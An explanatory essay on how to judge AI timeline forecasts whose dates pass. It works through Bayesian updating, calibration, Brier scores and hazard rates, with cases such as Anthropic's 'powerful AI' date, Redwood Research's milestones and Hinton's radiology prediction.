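# How to update on AI forecasters whose dated predictions miss by a year

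## What a missed date can tell an observer

AI forecasters try to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. They include AI researchers, company heads, economists and users of prediction websites. Many of their forecasts are dated, meaning they claim that a specific event will happen by or around a specific time. The event can be narrow, such as a driverless car crossing a city, or broad, such as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at virtually all cognitive work, though definitions vary. Governments, investors and people choosing careers plan around these dates, so it matters what they conclude when a date turns out wrong.

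Predicted dates can be too early or too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that most had underestimated it. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. Forecasters who predict too late a date seldom face much criticism, because by the time they are proved wrong people are discussing the event itself. Those who predict too early a date face more, because anyone can see that the date has passed and the event hasn't happened.

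Suppose a forecaster said in January 2025 that an AI system able to do all the work of a tax accountant would exist by January 2027. In January 2028, an observer finds that no such system exists.

### Three questions

After a missed date, an observer has to work out when the system will come, how far to trust the forecaster in future, and which of the forecaster's other claims to doubt. Answering one of these questions may not settle the others, but people who say "it was always hype" or "give it another year" are answering all three at once.

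Even someone who never read the forecast learns something about when AI will master tax from three years in which it didn't. How far they should move their own estimate depends on what they expected beforehand and on what AI systems learned to do in the meantime.

The more confidence a forecaster expressed in a date, the more trust they should lose when it is missed. Someone who said "almost certainly by January 2027" should lose much more than someone who said "by January 2027, if I had to pick a date".

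How much a missed date counts against a forecaster's other claims depends on how they connect to the one that failed. Suppose the forecaster had also said that AI systems' error rate on tax returns would halve every year, and that accountancy firms would cut half their staff within two years of the new system's arrival. The forecaster presumably picked 2027 because of the expected halving, so the miss counts against that claim. The staffing claim only concerns what happens after the system arrives, and it hasn't arrived, so that claim is roughly as credible as before.

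### A forecast is a set of chances over many dates

A single named year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Behind it there is usually some chance for next year, some for the year after, and some for never. Statisticians call the whole set a probability distribution. Suppose the tax forecaster had these chances in mind in January 2025, and never published them:

| The system arrives | Chance | Running total |
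|---|---|---|
| in 2025 | 10% | 10% |
| in 2026 | 25% | 35% |
| in 2027 | 20% | 55% |
| in 2028 | 15% | 70% |
| in 2029 | 10% | 80% |
| from 2030 to 2034 | 12% | 92% |
| later, or never | 8% | 100% |

The modal year, or mode, is the year the forecaster thinks most likely, which here is 2026. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The cumulative probability is 35% at the start of 2027 and rises by 20 points during that year, so the median falls around the start of October 2027, well after the mode.

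That gap can mislead observers. A forecaster who names only the most likely year will say "2026", and people may naturally repeat that as "by January 2027". Yet the forecaster in the table gave the system only a 35% chance of existing by then. By that forecast, the chance of a miss was 65%, and there was a 45% chance that the system still would not exist in January 2028.

Forecasts of new technology often have a long tail of late dates, because the event can't arrive before the forecast is made but could arrive any amount of time after it. A reader commenting on the philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (2026) compared this to planning a project. The listed steps may add up to four months while the best overall estimate is six, because some delays will turn up even though nobody can say which.

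The spread of a forecast is how widely the forecaster's probability is distributed over possible dates. A common way to state it is the 80% interval, which runs from the date with a 10% running total to the date with a 90% one. For the tax forecaster that means from the end of 2025 to early 2034. Real forecasts can be wider still. Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027* and, by reputation, a man who expects powerful AI soon. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo's modal year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would come by that point. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. (He and his colleagues have since moved earlier: Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the chance of such AI before 2028 at 35–65%,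 depending on which of them is forecasting.)

Ord objects to single-number forecasts because experts and the public read them differently. Academics may hope that people will hear a named year as a median, but he writes that most people hear it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

Newspapers have also confused the two measures. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, objected that the Washington Post had compared his old modal year with his new median. Between April 2025 and January 2026, his median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of between two and three years. Counting from his old modal year of 2027 adds a year that doesn't reflect any change in his forecast.

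### Bayes' rule in odds form

Once the observer knows what the forecaster meant, they can use Bayes' rule, a theorem about probability, to work out how much to change their mind. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which state how likely one hypothesis is relative to another. If a patient is four times as likely to be healthy as sick, the odds of sickness are 1 to 4, or a probability of one in five.

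The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is under one hypothesis divided by how probable it is under the other. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, works with the patient just mentioned, whose prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The patient tests positive on a test that comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 30%, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

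Counting patients gives the same result. Out of 100 such patients, 20 are sick and 18 of those test positive, while 80 are healthy and 24 of those test positive. So 18 of the 42 positive tests belong to sick people.

So the test was good evidence of sickness, but the patient is still more likely healthy than sick. People find this hard to accept. The philosopher James Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem*, says they usually mistake incremental evidence, which is how far a new fact should move a belief, for total evidence, which is where the belief should end up. Psychologists call this the base rate fallacy because people who commit it ignore how common the condition was to begin with.

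A missed date is evidence for the observer in the same way that a positive test is for the doctor. It counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the miss was less probable under that hypothesis than under its rival. Joyce makes this point about evidence in general in the main article of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003). If the miss was equally probable under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observer's odds don't change. An observer who thinks "a bad forecaster would have missed this" therefore also needs to estimate how often a good forecaster would have missed it, which depends on what "good" means.

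### Calibration and the Brier score

One part of being a good forecaster is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote a definition by the statistician Philip Dawid, who used rain as his example. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a chance of about 30%, and the same holds for every other figure the forecaster uses.

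People who make bold predictions about the world tend to give them too high a probability. Foster and Vohra cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected ten-year forecasts about politics and markets between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave their rosy scenarios a 65% chance on average, and 15% of those scenarios came about. The pessimists gave their bleak ones 70%, and 12% came about.

Foster and Vohra point out that Dawid's definition of calibration has no meaning when a forecaster never repeats a forecast. The observer is close to that position with the tax accountant prediction, because a single "by January 2027" gives no frequency to compare with the forecaster's confidence. The observer would need many of the forecaster's other predictions, sorted by how confident each one was.

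Calibration also differs from skill. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who says "50%" each morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. One who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet one is badly calibrated but much more useful.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. Brier (1950) proposed it for the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its modern form, it is the average squared gap between the probabilities and the outcomes, B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)², where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, from 0 for a forecaster who is always certain and right to 1 for one who is always certain and wrong. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for rain and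 for no rain, so its values are twice as large.

In a town where it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, while one who says 90% before rainy days and 10% before dry days gets 0.01, where lower is better.

### Why one miss does not settle the matter

An observer can check a forecaster's calibration on dates using the whole distribution. When an event happens, the observer looks up the probability the forecaster had given to its happening by that day. If the tax system arrived on the last day of 2028, the probability from the table would be 70%. The observer then does the same for every dated forecast the person has made. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) formally defines a forecaster as calibrated if these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

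Take the chance a forecaster gave each event of happening by the date it actually happened. If these chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, half of the events arrive after the forecaster's median date, a quarter arrive after the date by which the forecaster had given a 75% chance, and a tenth arrive after the 90% date. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) calls such forecasts "honest" because each stated chance can be taken at face value.

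A calibrated forecaster's median date passes before the event happens half the time. If ten such forecasters each gave a median date for a different, unrelated event, about five of those dates would pass before the event happened, even though nothing was wrong with the forecasts. A forecaster whose median dates never passed before the event would be setting them too late.

The evidence against a forecaster gets stronger as the delay grows, and how quickly depends on the spread of the forecast. Suppose two forecasters both had a median of January 2027 for the tax system, but one gave a 90% chance that it would exist by January 2028 and the other gave 60%. If it doesn't exist by then, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 10% chance and the second had given it 40%. The miss counts more against the first, though events with a 10% chance do happen. *Enforcing tail calibration when training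 probabilistic forecast models* notes that a forecaster can pass the calibration test overall and still be unreliable about extremes. A good record with medians is therefore weak support for what the same person thinks about a twenty-year wait.

The tax forecaster published only the words "by January 2027". If they referred to a modal year, as in the table, the forecast probability was 35% and the Brier score for the miss is about 0.12. If January 2027 was the median, the probability was 50% and the score is 0.25, the same as if the system had arrived on time. If the forecaster meant a deadline and was 90% sure the system would meet it, the score is 0.81.

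## Establishing what was forecast and what kind of miss it was

How much a miss matters depends on what the forecaster meant, so an observer should reread the original claim and work out what it committed the forecaster to before drawing any lesson from the miss.

### Recovering the original claim

A published date may be a median, a modal year, a deadline or something looser. In autumn 2025 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, gave March 2028 as the company's date for automated AI research, but he called it one of OpenAI's "internal goals" and said the company might be quite wrong about the dates. Redwood Research noted in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that it was unclear how far this was a prediction and how far an ambitious target. A company that misses a target may have planned badly, but it gave no probability to score.

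A date can also be the setting of a scenario. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in what was then their modal year, and their medians were somewhat later.

The observer then has to ask what event the date was for. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people can mean by AI "timelines", including the creation of a system with particular abilities, its first effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Two people who both say "2027" may mean events that are years apart.

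Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. If governments halted the training of new models next spring, a miss would be poor evidence against their reasoning. A condition that a forecaster thinks of only after the date has passed deserves much less weight.

### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

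Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given one of the most discussed dates in the field. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term "powerful AI" rather than AGI. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) repeats the definition from an earlier essay. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

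People often report Anthropic's claim as "AGI by early 2027". Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, collected the original wordings in late 2025 and found that they differ a good deal:

| Where the wording appeared | What Anthropic or Amodei wrote |
|---|---|
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | It "could come as early as 2026", but might take much longer |
| Anthropic's submission to the White House, March 2025 | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
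| Anthropic's blog post about that submission, March 2025 | "We expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" |

The blog post cites the essay for its date, but the essay makes a much weaker claim. "Could come as early as" suggests the early end of the distribution, while "we expect" suggests at least a median. Redwood treated the claim as a probability of about 50%, but allowed that 25% fits some of the wordings better.

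Under Bayes' rule, the size of the update depends heavily on which of those readings is right. Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, and so the chance of a miss at about 94%. If Anthropic meant 50%, a miss would be about 1.9 times as probable on Redwood's view as on Anthropic's (94 divided by 50). If Anthropic meant 25%, the ratio would be only about 1.25 (94 divided by 75), which barely favours Redwood. A hit would be much stronger evidence, favouring Anthropic's view by about 8 to 1 on the 50% reading and about 4 to 1 on the 25% reading.

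Redwood also tried to turn the definition into something that people could check. It reasoned that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- Carry out AI research and development with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people could.
- Do virtually all the remote scientific research at any given company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields.
- Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

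Redwood took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year but allowed Anthropic the first half, so it would call the prediction clearly false if AI systems were obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027. AI research is the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside the companies. The other two could take longer to judge, because an AI system might be able to do a job long before any employer gave it the information it needed.

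As of early December 2026, none of these dates has passed, so it is too early to call Anthropic's claim a failed prediction.

### How the claim stands in December 2026

Redwood also worked out what 2026 would have to look like if Anthropic were right. It took the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a comparable level of AI arrives in September 2027, and compressed it to about 60% of its length so that powerful AI would arrive in March. The result was a set of milestones, mostly about research engineers, the people who write and run the code for AI experiments:

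| Date | What Redwood's compressed timeline requires |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers work 1.8 times as fast with AI, which usually completes day-long tasks |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI can do virtually all AI research and development |
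| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Redwood itself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row. It based this partly on a finding by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, that the length of software task AI could complete half the time was growing exponentially. That trend pointed to about 16 hours by the end of 2026, far short of the many months in the table. Redwood also expected the last few skills AI lacked to be the hardest to develop, and thought powerful AI could arrive one to four years after engineering was automated.

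The opposing argument Redwood found most persuasive was that AI had gone from almost useless to fairly good as an independent software engineer in 18 months, so another 18 months might be enough to close the remaining gap. Redwood conceded that this trend was short and might not hold.

AI progress sped up more than Redwood expected. After an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the increase. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Lorica also notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence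 that METR found most informative.

Redwood had written that engineers working ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by about that much. Taken at face value, these figures would put Anthropic's engineers somewhere beyond the September row of the table. That probably places them too far along, because AI can speed up research in other ways, such as by helping to choose experiments, and because METR's range is so wide. Still, if METR's central estimate is roughly right, the pace in 2026 was closer to the timeline Redwood built for Anthropic than to Redwood's own.

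That doesn't make early 2027 likely. An AI system that could replace a company's human researchers would meet only the first of Redwood's three requirements. Lifland and colleagues estimated by several methods when one will arrive, with answers from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Powerful AI would have to come later still, so Anthropic's date will probably pass without it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some reason for caution, because METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

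Amodei's dates have since moved. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further off. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if the scaling laws (the regular gains in ability from training AI with more computing power) held for another year or two. Both statements reach into 2028. An observer should score each as a separate forecast, not as a replacement for the March 2025 claim.

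Anthropic could also say that conditions have changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to slow down, and in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that the company had put off training its next model. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay is at least six weeks. That could reasonably excuse a miss of a couple of months, but not a year, unless governments or rival companies impose a much longer slowdown.

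### Timing, direction and scope

Once a date really has passed, the observer can ask what went wrong. It helps to separate three kinds of error, which the tax forecast can illustrate:

- **Timing error.** The event comes, by roughly the route described, but at another time. AI systems' error rate on tax returns keeps halving, and a system that can do all of a tax accountant's work appears in 2029.
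- **Direction error.** The event doesn't come, or the trend or mechanism behind the forecast was wrong. The error rate stops falling in 2026 and stays where it is.
- **Scope error.** A narrower or weaker version of the event comes. By January 2027 an AI system can complete any household's tax return, but it can't advise a company on a merger.

If no such system exists in January 2028, the forecast is a pending miss. Nobody can know yet whether it was wrong only about timing, because that depends on whether the system arrives later. Calling it "right, but early" is therefore another forecast, and the observer should give it a probability. If the system does arrive, the pending miss becomes a late arrival.

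One remark can also contain several forecasts that fail in different ways. In autumn 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both periods have now passed.

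Hinton's date applied to AI's capability. A year after his forecast, researchers at Stanford University reported that their system had beaten the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays. In September 2025, Deena Mousa counted in *Works in Progress* more than 700 AI products for radiology that American regulators had cleared. Most did one narrow job, such as spotting signs of a stroke, and many did worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. A limited version of what Hinton described therefore came on time, which makes this a scope error. Whether AI can now beat radiologists at reading every kind of scan is harder to judge, because general-purpose models improved so much in 2026 that comparisons from 2025 are a weak guide.

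Hinton gave no separate forecast for adoption, but his advice only made sense if hospitals would use AI in place of doctors. Many hospitals did adopt AI. Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology department was using more than 250 AI models. Its doctors mostly used them as assistants, so AI spread without replacing doctors in the way his advice assumed.

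On jobs, Hinton has so far made a direction error. Lohr found that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. According to Mousa, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025, about 4% more than the year before, and average pay in the field had risen by almost half in a decade. An American doctor who entered radiology training in 2016 would have finished in about 2021, when Hinton expected AI to take over, and would have found employers short of staff.

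Mousa suggests some reasons. Reading scans takes up only about a third of a radiologist's working time, and the rest goes to things like talking to patients and other doctors. Regulators and insurers have also been reluctant to let AI work unsupervised. Neither reason depends on how well AI reads scans, so someone could have been right about the technology in 2016 and still have given bad career advice.

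Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about timing but not direction. That is a reasonable account of the capability forecast, but it narrows the claim nine years after he made it. It also doesn't cover his advice to stop training radiologists, which was about jobs. Radiologists' jobs may still disappear, in which case he will have been wrong about the timing of that change rather than its direction. Until they start to disappear, an observer has little reason to treat the jobs forecast as a timing error.

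### "Right, but early"

Hinton's defence is common. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how experts use it in a 1998 paper, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, and returned to the subject in a 2005 book. He asked specialists to predict political events in the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada several years ahead, and to state how confident they were. When the time was up, he asked them how far they agreed with various explanations of what had happened, including that they had been unlucky about timing.

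Experts whose predictions had failed rated that explanation 6.1 on average, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement, while those whose predictions had come true rated it 4.5. The gap was widest on the question of whether Quebec would break away from Canada, at 8.0 versus 4.4.

Experts who got a date right have no reason to complain about timing, so the gap between the two groups in such complaints is weak evidence of bias. It is more troubling that experts who had been wrong were still about as confident in their understanding of the forces at work as experts who had been right. When Tetlock asked about this confidence, the two groups' averages were 6.5 and 6.8. Under Bayes' rule, some of the experts who were wrong could keep most of their confidence if they had given their predictions a low probability to begin with, but it is hard to see how the rule could justify almost no difference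 between the groups.

Tetlock conceded that the defence can be legitimate, since some experts really are unlucky. For example, separatists lost Quebec's 1995 independence referendum by about one percentage point, so someone who had predicted Canada's break-up could fairly claim to have almost been right. But the close vote didn't show that the break-up would happen later, and Quebec is still part of Canada three decades on. An expert who used the vote to argue for a later break-up would have needed some further reason to think that support for separation would keep growing.

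### Telling a fair timing defence from an empty one

An observer can ask four things of a forecaster who claims to have been right but early.

Whether the intermediate milestones arrived in the order forecast helps show whether the forecaster was merely early or wrong about the route. Suppose the tax system is a year overdue and an observer thinks these two explanations equally likely. The chance that AI systems' error rate on tax returns would still be falling steadily might be 80% if the forecaster was merely early and 20% if the forecaster was wrong about the route. A steady fall then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that the forecaster was merely early from 50% to 80%, while a stalled rate lowers that probability to 20%. If the forecaster never named any milestones, the observer has much less evidence.

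The milestone has to be something the final event depends on. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Redwood judged in late 2025 that the 90% prediction had not come true, though it called the situation complicated. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was producing most of the code at major AI companies. The prediction seems to have come true late, perhaps in a slightly weaker form, which fits the view that Anthropic was right about the path of AI progress but wrong about its speed.

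It only modestly supports that view, though. Anthropic's staff reported in 2025 that AI was making them 20–40% faster, when it was probably already writing most of the code they committed. The share of code written by AI can rise a lot while useful work increases only slightly. Redwood complained that Anthropic hadn't published any other predictions for early 2026, so critics had to come up with milestones themselves.

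**Has the forecaster given a new date, with a stated spread?** Amodei's "as little as 1–2 years away", but possibly much further off, is compatible with almost any future, so nobody could hold him to it in 2029. When Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast in November 2026, each gave a probability that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. An observer can score those probabilities in January 2028 and compare them with the earlier ones. Forecasters who always put the event the same distance ahead, without probabilities, can keep claiming that only their timing was wrong.

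A forecaster whose prediction was a year too early, and who says the event is only delayed, should be able to name something that will have happened a year from now if that is true. Redwood said in advance what would change its own estimate. If engineers were working about three times as fast by June 2026, and AI was usually completing tasks of several weeks, it would raise its probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%. It also named the results that should make Anthropic change its mind.

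**Would the observer accept the same excuse from a rival?** Forecasters also make timing errors by predicting too late a date. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest software tasks AI could complete half the time would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that the figure would stay below about 40 hours. By early March, METR had put one new model at around 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the prediction already felt much too conservative. METR's margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone didn't refute the forecast. Because Cotra had published the percentiles, anyone could see how far off the forecast might be.

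Redwood's analysis has a similar problem. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Lifland and colleagues were also surprised. Less than three months before METR's report, the most aggressive version of their model put the chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer below 4%.

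If July 2027 comes without powerful AI, Redwood will have been right about the date and Anthropic wrong. But Anthropic will have been closer on the pace of progress, which Redwood underestimated if METR's central estimate is right. An observer who accepts Greenblatt's excuse that AI sped up sooner than anyone could have known should also accept Amodei's that it sped up a little too late, and should ask both of them for new probabilities.

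## Working out a new date for the event

Once an observer knows what the forecast meant and how it failed, they can estimate a new date for the event. The new estimate depends on which possible dates have already passed and on how much faster or slower AI has progressed than the forecaster expected. Adjusting for the passed dates is simpler because it takes only arithmetic.

### Crossing out the years that have passed

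The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that the event hasn't happened by time t. In the tax forecaster's table, the chance of a system by the start of 2028 was 55%, so S for that date was 45%. S for the start of 2030 was 20%.

If nothing has happened by time T, the chance that the event is still to come at some later time t is

S(t) / S(T)

For the tax system this is 20% divided by 45%. An observer in January 2028 who accepts the table should therefore see a 44% chance of still waiting in January 2030. In practice, the observer crosses out the years that have gone and scales up the rest until they add up to 100% again:

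| The system arrives | Chance in January 2025 | Chance in January 2028, with no system yet |
|---|---|---|
| in 2028 | 15% | 33% |
| in 2029 | 10% | 22% |
| from 2030 to 2034 | 12% | 27% |
| later, or never | 8% | 18% |

The median date has moved from October 2027 to October 2029, and the forecaster could announce that two-year delay without having changed their mind about anything.

The chance of arrival in the coming year has more than doubled since January 2025, and so has the chance of a very long wait. People find it hard to accept both at once. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, gave students a puzzle about a tourist waiting for a bus. The tourist knows that 60% of the city's routes are still running. If this one is, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the next six five-minute periods. At the start, the bus has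 a 60% chance of coming at all and a 10% chance of coming in the first five minutes. After 25 minutes without a bus, the chance of it coming at all has dropped to 20%, while the chance of it coming in the next five minutes has risen to 20%.

None of the 61 students who tried this puzzle or a similar one about a lost letter got all the numbers right. Many treated one of the two probabilities as fixed, as if it were a property of the bus route. Falk and colleagues found one other student with a simple method, which was to add four imaginary periods for the 40% chance that no bus was running. After 25 minutes, one real period and four imaginary ones are left, so the chance that the bus will come is one in five. The "later, or never" row serves the same purpose for the tax system, and an observer who leaves it out will always conclude that the event must be close.

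### Hazard rates

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it hasn't happened yet. For the tax system, it is 10% in 2025, 28% in 2026 (the 25 points forecast for that year divided by the 90 still left), and 33% in 2028 and 2029. It then averages about 17% a year from 2030 to 2034. The forecaster apparently thought that if the system hadn't arrived by the end of the decade, some part of the problem was probably much harder than it looked.

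How the hazard rate changes over time determines what a missed date does to the remaining wait. Suppose that at the start of 2025 three forecasters all gave the same milestone a median date two years away. At the start of 2028 it still hasn't happened. Their forecasts had different shapes, so the same miss leaves them in different places:

| Shape of the forecast | Chance of a miss this long | Chance of arrival in 2028 | New median |
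|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with a standard deviation of one year | 16% | 86% | 0.4 years away |
| Exponential | 35% | 29% | 2 years away |
| Lognormal, with a sigma of 1 | 34% | 29% | 2.2 years away |

Three years is one standard deviation after the median, and a normal distribution (a bell curve) has 16% of its probability beyond that point. The new median is the date with half of that 16% still beyond it, which is about 1.4 standard deviations after the old median, or 3.4 years after the forecast. The hazard rate keeps rising, so this forecaster should now expect the event very soon.

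In an exponential distribution the hazard rate never changes. Here it is about 29% a year, so the probability that the event still hasn't happened halves every two years, and the median date is always two years away, however long the observer has already waited.

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. With a sigma of 1, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the wait by about 2.7, so the event has roughly a two-thirds chance of coming between 0.7 and 5.4 years after the forecast. The hazard rate rises at first and then falls. If the event hasn't happened by the start of 2028, the median remaining wait is longer than it was at the time of the forecast, and after five years without the event it would be 2.6 years.

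After five years without the event, the normal forecast would put it about ten weeks away, but that forecast had given only about a 0.1% chance of a wait that long. An observer should have abandoned it well before then.

### Which shape fits

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, compared records of several everyday quantities, whose distributions are well known, with students' guesses. Human life spans and the running times of films roughly follow a bell curve, so a man of 96 probably won't live much longer. The reigns of pharaohs and the careers of members of the US House of Representatives have a roughly exponential tail, so the best guess adds the same number of years however long the reign or career has already lasted. Film takings follow a power law, in which a few enormous values raise the average, and the best guess is a multiple of the total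 so far. A film that has made $40 million will probably end up with about $60 million, and one that has made $6 million with about $9 million.

The students' guesses were mostly close to the best possible ones. They did worse on pharaohs, where they had the right shape of distribution in mind but greatly overestimated the length of a typical reign. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that people come across a reign or a film at a random moment. Someone who has followed a forecast from the start doesn't need that assumption, so only the general pattern carries over.

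A bell curve suits an AI project whose steps the developer has done before, such as training a somewhat larger model on computers it already owns. An exponential suits an event that might come in any year without warning, such as someone having a particular idea. A lognormal suits a date that depends on several uncertain things multiplied together, such as how much better AI must get and how fast it is improving. Forecasts of broad milestones such as AGI are mostly of this last kind, including Kokotajlo's from early 2026, whose tail runs past 2050.

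An observer who believes in a constant hazard rate usually doesn't know what it is, which is another reason to expect long tails. If they think median waits of two and eight years are equally likely, their overall median is 3.7 years. Three years without the event are evidence that it is harder than they thought, because this is about twice as probable if the median is eight years (77% against 35%). The chance of the two-year median therefore falls from 50% to 31%, and the median remaining wait grows to 5 years.

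### Dates that keep receding

A forecaster can honestly keep saying that AGI is a few years away, a pattern that people who follow AI often complain about. If their forecast is exponential with a median of two years, they should say "two years" in 2025 and "two years" again in 2028 if AGI hasn't arrived and nothing else has changed. If their forecast is lognormal, they should give a slightly longer wait in 2028.

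The pattern looks much worse when the forecaster states a narrow spread each time. If someone says "two years, give or take one" (the normal forecast in the table) and three years pass without the event, their own figures imply that it should now be about five months away. They need some new reason to say "two years, give or take one" again. If they make this forecast three times and miss by at least a year each time, the chance of such a record under their own forecasts is 16% cubed, or about 0.4%. For the exponential forecaster it is about 4%, which is also low enough that an observer should start to doubt the hazard rate.

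These figures assume that the misses are independent. A single mistake, such as underestimating how hard it is to make AI reliable, might have caused all three, in which case the second and third misses add less evidence. Overconfidence is still the most likely explanation for a run of misses by forecasts with a narrow spread. Bad faith becomes more plausible if the forecaster keeps the spread narrow after people have pointed out the earlier misses, particularly if short dates help them raise money or win attention.

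A median that stays the same as years pass also needs explaining. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, by which he meant roughly AI able to do almost all remote jobs, stayed at 2027 from 2022 until January 2025, according to the AI Futures Project, and moved to 2028 the following month. If his forecast had been exponential, three years without AGI would have moved his median to about 2030. His forecast must have been narrower than that, or he must have seen enough progress to cancel out the delay. When he moved the date, his stated reasons included an argument by two colleagues about the gaps between AI's benchmark scores and real work.

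### Why rational beliefs can drift

Forecast dates that keep moving later seem to violate a basic principle of rational belief. If a forecaster can already tell that they will be less confident next year, they should apparently be less confident now.

The exponential forecast shows where this goes wrong. At the start of 2025, the forecaster gives an 82% chance that the event will happen within five years. After three empty years only two of the five are left, and the chance is down to 50%. The forecaster could have seen that fall coming. But in 2025 there was also a 65% chance that the event would have happened by the start of 2028, and then the probability would have gone up to 100%. The two cases balance:

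65% × 100% + 35% × 50% ≈ 82%

Bayes' rule requires only that the average of a forecaster's possible future beliefs equals their present belief. The forecaster can still expect to move in one direction most of the time, as long as a larger move in the other direction is possible. In the first year, the exponential forecaster's probability has a 71% chance of falling from 82% to 75% and a 29% chance of rising to 100%.

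The same requirement limits how much people can expect their estimates to change. Someone who gives a claim a 5% chance shouldn't think it more than 25% likely that they will ever give it 20%, because otherwise their average future belief would be above 5%. Suppose a sceptic gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030 but thinks next year's models will probably impress them enough to raise that to 20%. These beliefs are inconsistent, and the sceptic should raise the estimate today. By the same reasoning, someone who is 95% sure of AGI by 2030 shouldn't think it more than 25% likely that they will ever drop to 80%.

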